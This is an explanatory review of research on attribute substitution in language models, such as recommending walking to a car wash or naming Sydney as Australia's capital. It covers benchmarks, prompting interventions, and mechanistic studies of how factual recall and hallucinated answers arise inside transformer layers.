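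Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the question to measure how much each one affected the answer. In the six models that recommended walking, changing "just 100m away" to "100km away" had about 9 to 38 times as much effect as changing the errand to buying a coffee. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio was between 1.2 and 19. Li and colleagues therefore don't rely on the exact ratios. A change from 100 metres to 100 kilometres is extreme, and there is no obvious way to change the errand by an equal amount. The experiment shows that the wording of the distance affects the answer, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

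### The Heuristic Override Benchmark

To see how common such errors are, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts, which they call the Heuristic Override Benchmark. In 142 of them, a tempting cue conflicts with an unstated requirement. The cue might be that something is near, quick or cheap, or that a place sounds suitable. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers. Average accuracy on the 142 prompts was 84.2%, but it depended heavily on the requirement:

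| Requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The method must be able to do the job | You can't carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | You can't drive on a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| The place must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The steps or timing must work | The shop must be open | 81.7% |

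The first type was the hardest for 12 of the 14 models, although results ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A general tendency to follow the easy cue would not by itself produce such a large gap between types of requirement. The gap may arise because people often mention flat tyres and closed shops but rarely write that a car must be at the car wash, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

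Nineteen scenarios came with strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened. In the car-wash example, the distance went from 50 metres to a ten-minute walk to about two miles. Changing the heuristic attribute changed the answers, as the test requires, but this doesn't separate the two readings. A model that used only the distance would also recommend driving two miles, and would be right without taking the car into account. All three versions of this example also leave out the purpose of the trip, which is to wash the car, so "drive" isn't clearly the right answer to any of them.

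Li and colleagues warn that other variants changed too much at once. In one version, meant to make the requirement explicit, the question became how to get the car to the car wash. They also wrote 141 prompts in which the requirement no longer applied, for example because the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. Of the 100 they checked, only four differed from the originals by a small enough edit. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which situations cause errors than of why they do.

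### Do correct answers come from understanding the requirement?

A model that always recommends driving will get the car-wash question right. To detect this, Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, with 100 closely matched pairs of questions. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the reason to avoid carrying the item. Human raters confirmed that each edit reversed the best choice. Li and colleagues then measured how often ten models made the choice that the requirement calls for, both when it applied and when it didn't:

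| | Requirement applies | Requirement doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

An ideal respondent would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. All ten models more often acted on a requirement that didn't apply than missed one that did. The easy cue can't explain the first kind of error, because following it would have given the right answer. The human figures are somewhat too favorable, since Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

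The exception was again the requirement that an object be present. The models averaged 73% accuracy when this requirement applied, compared with at least 92% for each of the other types. For example, when someone wanted new tyres fitted to their car at a shop across the street, the models gave the correct answer, to drive, only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every question of this type right, while GPT-5.4 got 47% right. Not all strong models make this error, then, though the publicity around the car-wash question may have helped some of them.

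### Making the real question easier to notice

If models neglect the purpose of the trip, making it more prominent should help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. With no extra instructions, it never recommended driving. When the prompt added facts about the user, including that their car was parked in the driveway, it recommended driving 30% of the time. When the prompt instead told it to describe the situation, task, action and result before answering, it recommended driving 85% of the time.

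All 17 correct responses in that last condition described the task as mainly about the car, and the three wrong ones described it as mainly about the person. The model seems to have answered whichever question it wrote down, which is the clearest sign of the strong reading in the car-wash experiments. But this was one model and one question. The distance experiment measured immediate answers, which the model may produce differently from answers it gives after writing down the task.

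The instruction also doesn't work reliably in a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when given only this instruction. With the same instruction inside two versions of a long prompt for a real product, the model answered correctly 0% and 30% of the time.

Jo didn't include a version of the question in which walking was right, so some of the improvement could come from a general shift towards driving. Li and colleagues found this kind of problem with other instructions. When they asked GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, it got 74.8% of the prompts in their 500-prompt benchmark right all ten times, up from 65.8%. On the matched pairs, the instruction hardly affected accuracy when the requirement applied, and GPT-5.4 acted on requirements that didn't apply about 5 percentage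 points more often. The instruction clearly helped the model tell whether the requirement applied in only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction in their main analysis, and the gain was small.

### Mentioning the problem and going ahead anyway

People usually don't notice when they make an attribute substitution, but some models mention the problem and still give the wrong answer. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that can't work, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests include numbers that invite a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the error 54.8% of the time. This result doesn't show how often models make such errors in ordinary use, because the researchers kept and revised the requests that made a strong model fail.

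For 44% of the requests, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem but complied anyway. This is closer to excessive willingness to help than to judging one attribute by another. Failures were more common when requests contained more numbers, which fits a distracting cue, but longer requests may also be harder in other ways.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't use it. They took cases in which four models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the original task. Every model then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is not surprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem. The result doesn't show whether models also had the knowledge in the cases where they never mentioned it, which most resemble attribute substitution.

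### Reconstructing the question from the reasoning

Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, apply something like the strong reading to hallucinations in general. They suggest treating a model as if it first turned the user's question, q, into its own interpretation, q*, and then answered q*. A hallucination would then be an answer to the wrong question. Their method, Trace Inversion, uses this idea to decide when a model should decline to answer:

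1. The model answers q and writes out its reasoning, called a trace.
2. A language model sees only the trace and reconstructs the question it seems to answer. This gives q*.
3. The system compares q with q*. If they differ too much, it declines to answer.

The comparison combines votes from three checks. The first calculates how similar the two questions are in meaning, using a numerical representation of each. The second prompts a language model to judge whether they have the same framing, intent and context. The third uses Granite Guardian, a model for detecting risky outputs, to check whether q supports q*.

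In one example, a grandson and his grandfather were trying to book an Uber, and the model is asked who was not comfortable using the phone. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should decline. The method reconstructed a question from a gpt-oss-120b trace about who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable. A model could answer that with a stereotype about older people. This is very close to attribute substitution, since a judgement about what is typical replaces a fact about two particular people.

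Gourabathina and colleagues tested Trace Inversion with four models (phi-4, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and gpt-oss-120b) on nine datasets, covering areas including mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension, misconceptions, propaganda and social bias. They measured abstention accuracy, which is how often the system chooses correctly between answering and declining. Trace Inversion beat all five rival methods in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. Its average gain over the best rival was 8.7 percentage points.

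The gain shows that a mismatch between q and q* helps predict errors, but not that the model was answering q*. Showing that would require checking whether the wrong answers to q are correct answers to q*, which abstention accuracy doesn't measure. A confused trace could also lead to a poor reconstruction even if the model never changed the question, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

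The method had its biggest advantage on datasets that include unanswerable questions. Its accuracy was 3 to 7 points lower on these than on comparable datasets without them, while the accuracy of the other methods fell by 14 to 20 points on average. To solve a maths problem with a missing number, a model has to invent the number, which is likely to appear in the reconstructed question. But a model doesn't need to add anything to a question about a capital, because that question has an answer.

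This suggests that Trace Inversion could miss the Sydney error. If a model's trace contains "the capital of Australia is Sydney", the obvious reconstruction is "What is the capital of Australia?" That matches the original question, so the system would not catch the wrong answer. I infer this from how the method works, since Gourabathina and colleagues don't report a test on capitals. Their results offer a little support. Rival methods did better in three cases, all on datasets that draw on factual knowledge. One model was the exception on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and two were exceptions on Knowledge Crosswords, where models fill in missing facts in a network. But Trace Inversion did best on MMLU with the other three models, so it must catch some factual errors.

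Sydney's prominence may have raised its logit, or the model may have internally answered a question about the largest city. The method would miss the error either way, because neither process has to appear in the trace. It is more likely to work on the infertile rabbits example, where the reasoning model wrote down how it had changed the question.

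## How does a model recall a fact, and where can a correlated answer enter?

A model's written answer doesn't show how the model reached it, so researchers also study the numbers the model computes along the way. Most of this work covers facts the model gets right. It is still relevant to the Sydney error because it shows where in the process a related name could become more likely as the answer.

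A model processes text in a series of layers, roughly 30 to 50 in most of the models discussed here. It keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token, and every layer adds to this vector. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an MLP, which processes one position at a time and seems to supply much of the stored knowledge. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the logits for the next token. In "Australia has the capital city of", the final position is the word "of", so information about Australia has to reach that position before the model can answer "Canberra".

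### Three steps to a correct answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They used about 1,200 sentences for each model, all of which the model completed correctly. They describe three steps:

1. The vector at the last token of the subject's name gathers many attributes of the subject.
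2. Information about the relation reaches the final position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers pick out the requested attribute from the subject's vector and copy it to the final position.

To find the order of these steps, they blocked the final position from receiving information from other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking information from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking information from the other words, which include the relation, lowered it by 35–45% in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

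To see what the subject's vector contains, Geva and colleagues applied to it the calculation that normally turns the final vector into logits. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

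This measure counts almost any uncommon word from those paragraphs, so it tracks co-occurrence more than true facts. The top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". For Australia, both Sydney and Canberra would count. A correlated answer can first enter when the model processes the subject. In "Australia has the capital city of", the model processes "Australia" without access to the word "capital", so it cannot yet use that word to rule out Sydney.

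The third step therefore has to be selective. In 68.2% of the sentences, the eventual answer was the top word in the combined output of at least one layer's attention heads, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs at the final position. The same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads did more than pass on the most prominent word.

### How well has this account held up?

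Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, found the same order of steps in all four of the newer models tested, which had roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test copied the vector at the final position from one prompt into another. Suppose the model is completing a sentence about the capital of France. If a vector copied from a sentence about the language of France changes the answer from "Paris" to "French", the vector carried the relation. If a vector copied from a sentence about the capital of Japan changes the answer to "Tokyo", it carried the specific answer. The relation took effect 10 to 16 layers before the specific answer did, or 4 to 10 layers before under a stricter definition of taking effect.

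Agarwal also copied vectors from prompts about the language of Japan into prompts about the capital of France. At the most effective middle layer, models gave answers like "French" 79–86% of the time, although neither prompt had asked for the language of France. On the strong reading, attribute substitution could work in much the same way. The final position would carry the wrong relation, and the remaining steps would correctly retrieve the answer to a different question. If "largest city" replaced "capital" in a question about Australia, the model would retrieve Sydney. Since Agarwal made the swap artificially, the experiment shows that models can behave this way but not that they do so on their own.

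The first step varies more between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention contributes more in models based on Qwen. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for small sets of layers that could process the subject and still produce the right answer, but from which no layer could be removed. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent, and most had at least one alternative set that worked. A country's capital is therefore unlikely to be stored in one place that either works or fails.

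In other work, recall looks more like choosing among several answers than retrieving one. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied questions whose answer depends on the year, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010 (Real Madrid) or 2020 (Juventus). When they copied the subject's vector from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the logit of the first year's answer rose and that of the second year's fell. Answers for other years hardly changed. Information about the year also reached the final position without passing through the subject, and the effects of the two routes added up. The competition between answers resembles that between Canberra and Sydney, except that each of Ronaldo's clubs is the right answer for some year.

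### Adding up partial support

The idea that separate contributions add up comes from earlier work by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, using 106 short prompts about ten relations, such as "Fact: England has the capital city of". They found four kinds of component that raise the right answer's logit, most of which can't produce the answer alone:

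| Component | What it adds to the logits | Share of the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Support for facts about the subject, even if they don't fit the question | 18% |
| Relation heads | Support for many answers of the requested kind, whatever the subject | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both kinds of support, usually with extra for the right answer | 27% |
| MLPs at the final position | Support for many answers of the requested kind | 30% |

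The shares leave out several components that lowered the right answer's logit.

For example, when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still added substantial support for "basketball". When the prompt was "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model's three highest logits were for France, Belgium and Paris. Belgium is a country and Paris is closely connected to the Eiffel Tower, but only France is both a country and closely connected to the tower.

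### How direct logit attribution works

Chughtai and colleagues separated these contributions with a method called direct logit attribution. It works because the final vector is a sum of everything that the components have added to it. Apart from a rescaling step, each token's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector, so each component's part can be calculated separately:

z(v) ≈ Σ u(v) · o(c)

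Here o(c) is what component c added to the vector at the final position, u(v) is the fixed set of weights for token v, and the sum runs over all components.

An attention head's output is itself a sum of what it copied from each earlier position, so the method can divide its contribution further. This is what one mixed head added when the prompt was "The Taj Mahal is in the country of":

| Source of the information | India | Pakistan |
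|---|---|---|
| "The Taj Mahal" | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| "is in the country of" | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Whole head | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The head favoured the right answer, but it gave a neighbouring country more than 80% as much support.

Chughtai and colleagues use this split to sort heads into three types. A head is a subject head if, averaged over the prompts for one relation, more than ten times as much of its support for the right answer comes from the subject as from the relation words. A relation head has more than ten times as much from the relation words, and all other heads are mixed. They acknowledge that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The method also measures only what a component adds directly to the logits, not its influence through later components.

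### Which cities gain from a question about capitals?

The relation heads for capitals favoured some cities over others, and this pattern hardly changed from one country to another. The favoured cities weren't all capitals. For a prompt about England's capital, the most important relation head supported words including London and Paris, but also Mumbai, Philadelphia and Chicago. The MLPs supported Budapest and Oslo, but also Birmingham, Cincinnati and Manchester. In this model, then, an answer "of the requested kind" seems to mean a city rather than a capital, so Sydney could gain support simply for being a city.

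These components are also important for getting the answer right. Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct contribution of each type in turn and measured the average loss, a score that rises as the right answer becomes less probable. A loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L), which gives these figures for the prompts about capitals:

| Contribution removed | Typical probability of the right capital |
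|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Subject heads | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 7% |
| Relation heads | 1.3% |
| MLPs | 1.1% |

Removing the components that mostly ignore the country did the most damage, probably because the model was then much less likely to name any city. One of the ten countries tested was Brazil, where São Paulo is larger than the capital, Brasília, but the figures are averages over all ten, so they don't show how the model handled such exceptions.

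### How Sydney could win without a second question

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the additive idea with a program that checks whether a number is divisible by 6. The program gives "yes" one point if the number is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, while "no" always gets 1.5 points. For 12, "yes" gets two points and wins, but for 4 it gets only one, so "no" wins. Neither test is enough alone, but adding their points gives the right answer as long as the weights are right. If divisibility by 2 earned two points, the program would wrongly output "yes" for 4.

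A model could make the same kind of mistake about Australia. The numbers below are invented:

| Component | Canberra | Sydney | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Total logit | 5.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Sydney has the highest total score, by 1. It scores highest only in the subject heads' output, but every component adds something to its total. None of the components determines which Australian city is the largest. The subject heads raise Sydney's score because Sydney is strongly linked to Australia, and they might do the same if the question were about Australia's currency.

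This fits the weak reading, because the support for Canberra still counts. Without the subject heads, Canberra would win by 4 to 3.5.

The strong reading is also compatible with addition. If the final position carried the relation "largest city", the mixed heads would boost "Sydney", and the model would still add up the contributions. Agarwal's method could help test for this. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, but correctly gives Ankara as Turkey's capital and Istanbul as its largest city. Researchers could copy the final position's vector from a middle layer of the prompt about Australia into the same layer of a prompt about Turkey's capital. If the answer changed to "Istanbul", the vector probably carried "largest city". If it stayed "Ankara", the model had probably represented the relation correctly and the error arose elsewhere.

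The relation could also be right but too vague. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) studies simple formulas that each turn a subject's vector into the answer for one relation. The paper applies each formula to the subjects of other relations and finds that the formulas pick out broad properties. For example, the formulas for the country of a capital city and the country of a food both pick out "country of X". If "capital" and "largest city" overlapped similarly, as "city of X", the relation might not be precise enough to exclude Sydney. This is speculative, because the example covers different relations and the formulas only approximate what a model does.

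### Limits of the additive account

Like Geva and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues studied successful recall. They kept only prompts for which the right answer had one of the ten highest logits, and it usually had the highest. Their evidence shows that wrong answers receive partial support, but not that this support causes errors. They also used few prompts, which were handwritten, although they found the same three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

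Relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject in the larger Pythia model. One head in Pythia-6.9B supported basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, even though it took its information from the relation words. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that facts about the player had already moved to those words. When they blocked this movement, the head supported much the same sports for every player. If larger models handle capitals the same way, their relation heads could favour Canberra when the country is Australia. This might partly explain why larger models make fewer mistakes about capitals, but nobody has tested it.

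Subject heads in general probably don't ignore the question completely. Chughtai and colleagues found a few that paid more attention to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city. In the models that Niwa and colleagues studied, which heads took information from the subject depended far more on the relation than on the year. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to tell which of five relations a text was about. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time using the heads' full outputs and about 65% of the time using only what the heads had copied from the first-named entity, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of that 65% may come from the type of subject, since a text about a river is unlikely to be about someone's spouse.

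### Right answers that come from cues

A model that says Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden may remember this fact about the author, or it may go by her Swedish-sounding name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* argues that earlier studies mixed such cases together because they selected sentences only by whether the answer was right. It introduces a method called PRISM for building test sets that separate four scenarios:

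- Generic language modelling: the model continues ordinary text, with no fact to complete.
- Guesswork: the model gives a suitable type of answer, but the answer is among its top three for only one wording of the question.
- Heuristics recall: the answer is among the top three for at least five wordings, but comes from a cue such as the sound of a name. The subjects are invented, so the model can't have learned anything about them.
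- Exact fact recall: the answer is equally stable and also correct, the subject is well known, and the researchers' checks find no cue that would explain the answer.

They then compared what happens inside GPT-2 XL in each scenario. One method, causal tracing, disrupts the subject's name and then restores parts of the computation one at a time to see which of them bring the answer back. The researchers also repeated Geva and colleagues' test of blocking information from the subject:

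| Scenario | Example | What mattered most | Fall in the answer's probability when the subject was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → other | Late layers at the final position, especially MLPs | 7% |
| Guesswork | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → Ohio (he was from Philadelphia) | Late layers at the final position, especially MLPs | 40% |
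| Heuristics recall | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → Japan | No position stood out in causal tracing; the answer seemed to come from MLPs at the final position | Little or none |
| Exact fact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore | Middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject | Up to 80% |

Geva and colleagues' account of the subject's role fits exact recall even better than it fit their own data. However, the relation words mattered less in exact recall than in their study, and mattered most for guesswork and generic text. The researchers conclude that Geva and colleagues' results probably averaged over recall and guessing. When the researchers combined three scenarios in one sample, causal tracing produced much the same results as for exact recall alone, even though exact recall made up only a third of the sample. Averaged results can therefore hide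 cases in which a model used a shortcut.

Heuristics recall includes answers prompted by the wording of the question as well as answers cued by a name. For example, the model answers "Canada" for the citizenship of the invented Balo Windhair, and it also tends to name Canada when "he" or "she" replaces the name. Cues from the wording don't depend on the subject, which may explain why the figure for heuristics recall is surprisingly low even though cues from a name have to come from the subject.

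The subjects in the heuristics group are invented, so sentences about them have no right answers. Evidence that cues can produce right answers comes from a separate check of the 1,209 sentences that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly in CounterFact, the dataset Geva and colleagues used. In 510 of them, the answer could have come from a cue: 335 from the wording, 155 from a name and 20 from both.

The check for names is close to a test of attribute substitution. The researchers asked the model in which country or city a name is common, then checked whether its answer to the original question was among the ten most likely replies. In the Lindgren example, the target attribute is where she was born and the heuristic attribute is where her name is common. A match doesn't prove that the model used the name. Someone with a Swedish name is usually from Sweden, so a model that remembered the fact would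 match too. In the 510 cases, then, a cue may have been enough, but the number that depended on one could be much lower.

The internal differences between scenarios could help narrow this down. The researchers trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from the causal-tracing results. Its accuracy was 72% for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from differences between the test sets, such as the invented names in one of them.

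## What happens inside a model when it gives a wrong answer?

Studies of correct answers suggest several points at which a name like "Sydney" could gain support, but they can't show which ones matter when a model gets a fact wrong. Several groups have therefore recorded and altered models' internal computations during errors. If attribute substitution causes an error, the model should process the subject much as it does in correct recall, and the wrong answer should be connected to that subject. If the model is guessing without any clue, the subject's name should affect the answer much less.

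### Two places where recall can fail

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) collected about 80,000 sentences to complete, such as "The capital city of France is". They had Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J complete the sentences, and looked for the step at which each error arose.

In successful recall, MLPs in the lower layers add information about the subject, and attention heads in the upper layers select the part that the question asks for. To check the first step, the researchers converted what each MLP added at the subject's name into logits, much as Geva and colleagues did with the subject's vector. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they assumed that the model had retrieved it but failed to select it, which they call an extraction error. Otherwise, they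 call the mistake an enrichment error, because the model had added too little information about the subject.

| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences completed correctly | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Errors that were enrichment errors | 22% | 30% | 67% |
| Errors that were extraction errors | 78% | 70% | 33% |

Extraction errors fit attribute substitution better, because the model seems to have the right answer available but gives another. Yu and colleagues also report that in many of these cases Llama-2 tended to ignore the relation and name something closely associated with the subject, or sometimes the subject itself. For example, it gave Chicago as the birthplace of the singer Darrell Nulisch, who comes from Dallas. Nulisch sings the blues, which Chicago is famous for, so the answer may have come from the genre, though the researchers didn't test this.

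To test causation, the researchers added random noise to the subject's name and kept the noise that reduced the wrong answer's lead over the right one. They then swapped one component's output at a time between the runs with and without noise to see which components accounted for the change. Lower-layer MLPs at the subject's name mattered most for enrichment errors, and upper-layer attention at the final position mattered most for extraction errors.

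The noise made the model prefer the right answer in 55% of trials for extraction errors, but in only 14% for enrichment errors. Adding noise to the name "Australia" shouldn't help a model recall Canberra unless the name was giving even more support to another answer. This looks like the competition that the weak reading describes.

The percentages in the table are rough, for two reasons. First, a word ranked at random has a 1% chance of passing the test in any one layer. If Llama-2's 32 layers were independent, it would have a 28% chance of passing in at least one. They aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but the model may still never have learned the answers to some of the questions counted as extraction errors. Second, the dataset contains mistakes. One of the three extraction errors that Yu and colleagues print is Llama-2's answer that Vladimir Nabokov was born in Russia.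 The dataset gives Germany, but the model was right, since Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg.

The researchers also measured how strongly the right and wrong answers were associated with the subject. They did this by comparing the vectors that the model starts with for the two names, before any layer has changed them:

| Association with the subject | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|
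| Right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |

The wrong answer has the stronger association in both columns, so a preference for associated names isn't limited to errors where the model seems to have retrieved the right answer. About 700 of the sentences ask for a capital, but the researchers don't give separate results for them.

### Errors that depend on the subject

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by whether the wrong answer depended on the person named in the prompt. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Whenever a model was wrong, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct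 answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

They illustrate the difference with birthplaces. A model that knows nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston might say she was born in Portland, which would be an unassociated error. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago would be making an associated error, because Obama's name often appears with Chicago. (Obama was born in Honolulu.)

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
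|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Only about 15% of the errors were associated, but the share was much higher for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. For Llama-3-8B, associated errors made up about 1% of errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular.

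This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yu and colleagues, who classed 78% of Llama-2's errors as extraction errors, because the two studies measured different things. One tested whether the right answer showed up while the model was processing the subject, and the other tested whether the wrong answer depended on the subject's name. The studies also used different questions, and a model is more likely to have learned the language of a film than the name of an obscure person's mother.

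Cheang and colleagues then compared how the model produced each group of answers. Working a few layers at a time, they disrupted the vectors at the subject's name, the attention from the final position to that name, and the vector at the final position. The same parts of the model mattered for associated errors as for correct answers, at similar depths, and all of them mattered less for unassociated errors. The attention result is partly a consequence of the method, because the researchers had used attention to sort the errors, but the other two results are independent evidence.

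The vectors at the final position show the same split. At first, the vectors for all the questions in a group were nearly alike, with an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. By layer 25 of Llama-3-8B, similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, because information about each person had made the vectors differ. It was still about 0.5 for unassociated errors, where the questions' shared wording had more influence.

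An associated error doesn't have to be the answer to another relation. If a model gives the wrong name for someone's father, that name might belong to the person's brother, a colleague or a stranger with the same surname. The researchers don't report how the wrong names were related to the subject. A simple test of the strong reading would be to check in their data how often the name given as someone's father belonged to another close relative.

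### Why associated errors are hard to detect

Developers would like to catch wrong answers by monitoring a model's internal state or its confidence. Cheang and colleagues tested several such signals. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal from Llama-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
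|---|---|---|
| Vector at the final position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Vector at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the final position to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five answers to the same question | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The probability of the answer did not help detect associated errors. A system that warned users whenever an answer had a low probability would catch many blind guesses but miss an answer like "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace. It would also miss the Sydney error if that error works the same way.

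Training a model to refuse questions ran into the same problem. The researchers taught Llama-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while still answering 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so refusing at random would have avoided associated errors just as well. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

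Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. That fairly summarizes the gap between the columns, but a score of 0.69 is clearly better than chance, so the final vector must contain some information that separates associated errors from correct answers.

### A class of answer, then a particular one

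Unlike these two studies, *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) controlled what prompted the wrong answer, by placing an irrelevant sentence before each question. In one example, a statement that Honda produces the Honda Civic came before a question about the original language of the film *A Secret*. Llama-3 8B answered "French" when given only the question and "Japanese" when the statement came first.

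The researchers paired each of 27,600 questions with 3,900 sentences, making about 106 million prompts. Adding a sentence changed 38% of Llama-3 8B's answers and 48% of Mistral 7B's. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, partly because many of the original answers were wrong.

They propose that the model first settles on a class of answer, such as languages, and then uses a feature of something in the prompt to choose a member of that class. For example, Honda is Japanese, so the model chooses Japanese as the language. To check this, they read 500 answers that entered the model's top three only when the sentence was present. Of these, 84% belonged to the right class, 82% used a recognisable feature of the sentence, and 71% did both. The 82% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the selection already favoured answers that came from the sentence.

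The same order appeared across the layers. In one language question, Llama-3's top-ranked word was "languages" in the middle layers, then "English", and only in the last layer "Japanese".

Multiple-choice questions provide separate evidence that models can settle on a class of answer before choosing a specific one. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that four open models moved the valid options to the top of their rankings in roughly the first half of the layers and chose among them later. The researchers also copied the vector at the answer position from a question about whether a review was positive or negative into a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers.

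Something similar may happen with capitals. In the model that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the components that responded to a question about capitals supported cities in general as answers. If the class is "city", Sydney fits as well as Canberra, and something else has to determine which one the model gives.

Cheng and colleagues looked for what decides. They added noise either to the names in the irrelevant sentence or to the subject of the question, then restored the original vectors one at a time. This revealed two routes, which they call circuits. One carries information from the question's subject and starts to take effect around layer 8. The other carries information from the irrelevant sentence and reaches the final position from about layer 17. Both were active whichever answer won. What differed was their relative strength, which the researchers measured by how much a restored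 vector favoured that route's answer:

| | Largest effect of the sentence's route | Largest effect of the question's route |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence's answer won | 2.28 | 1.10 |
| The question's answer won | 1.25 | 1.37 |

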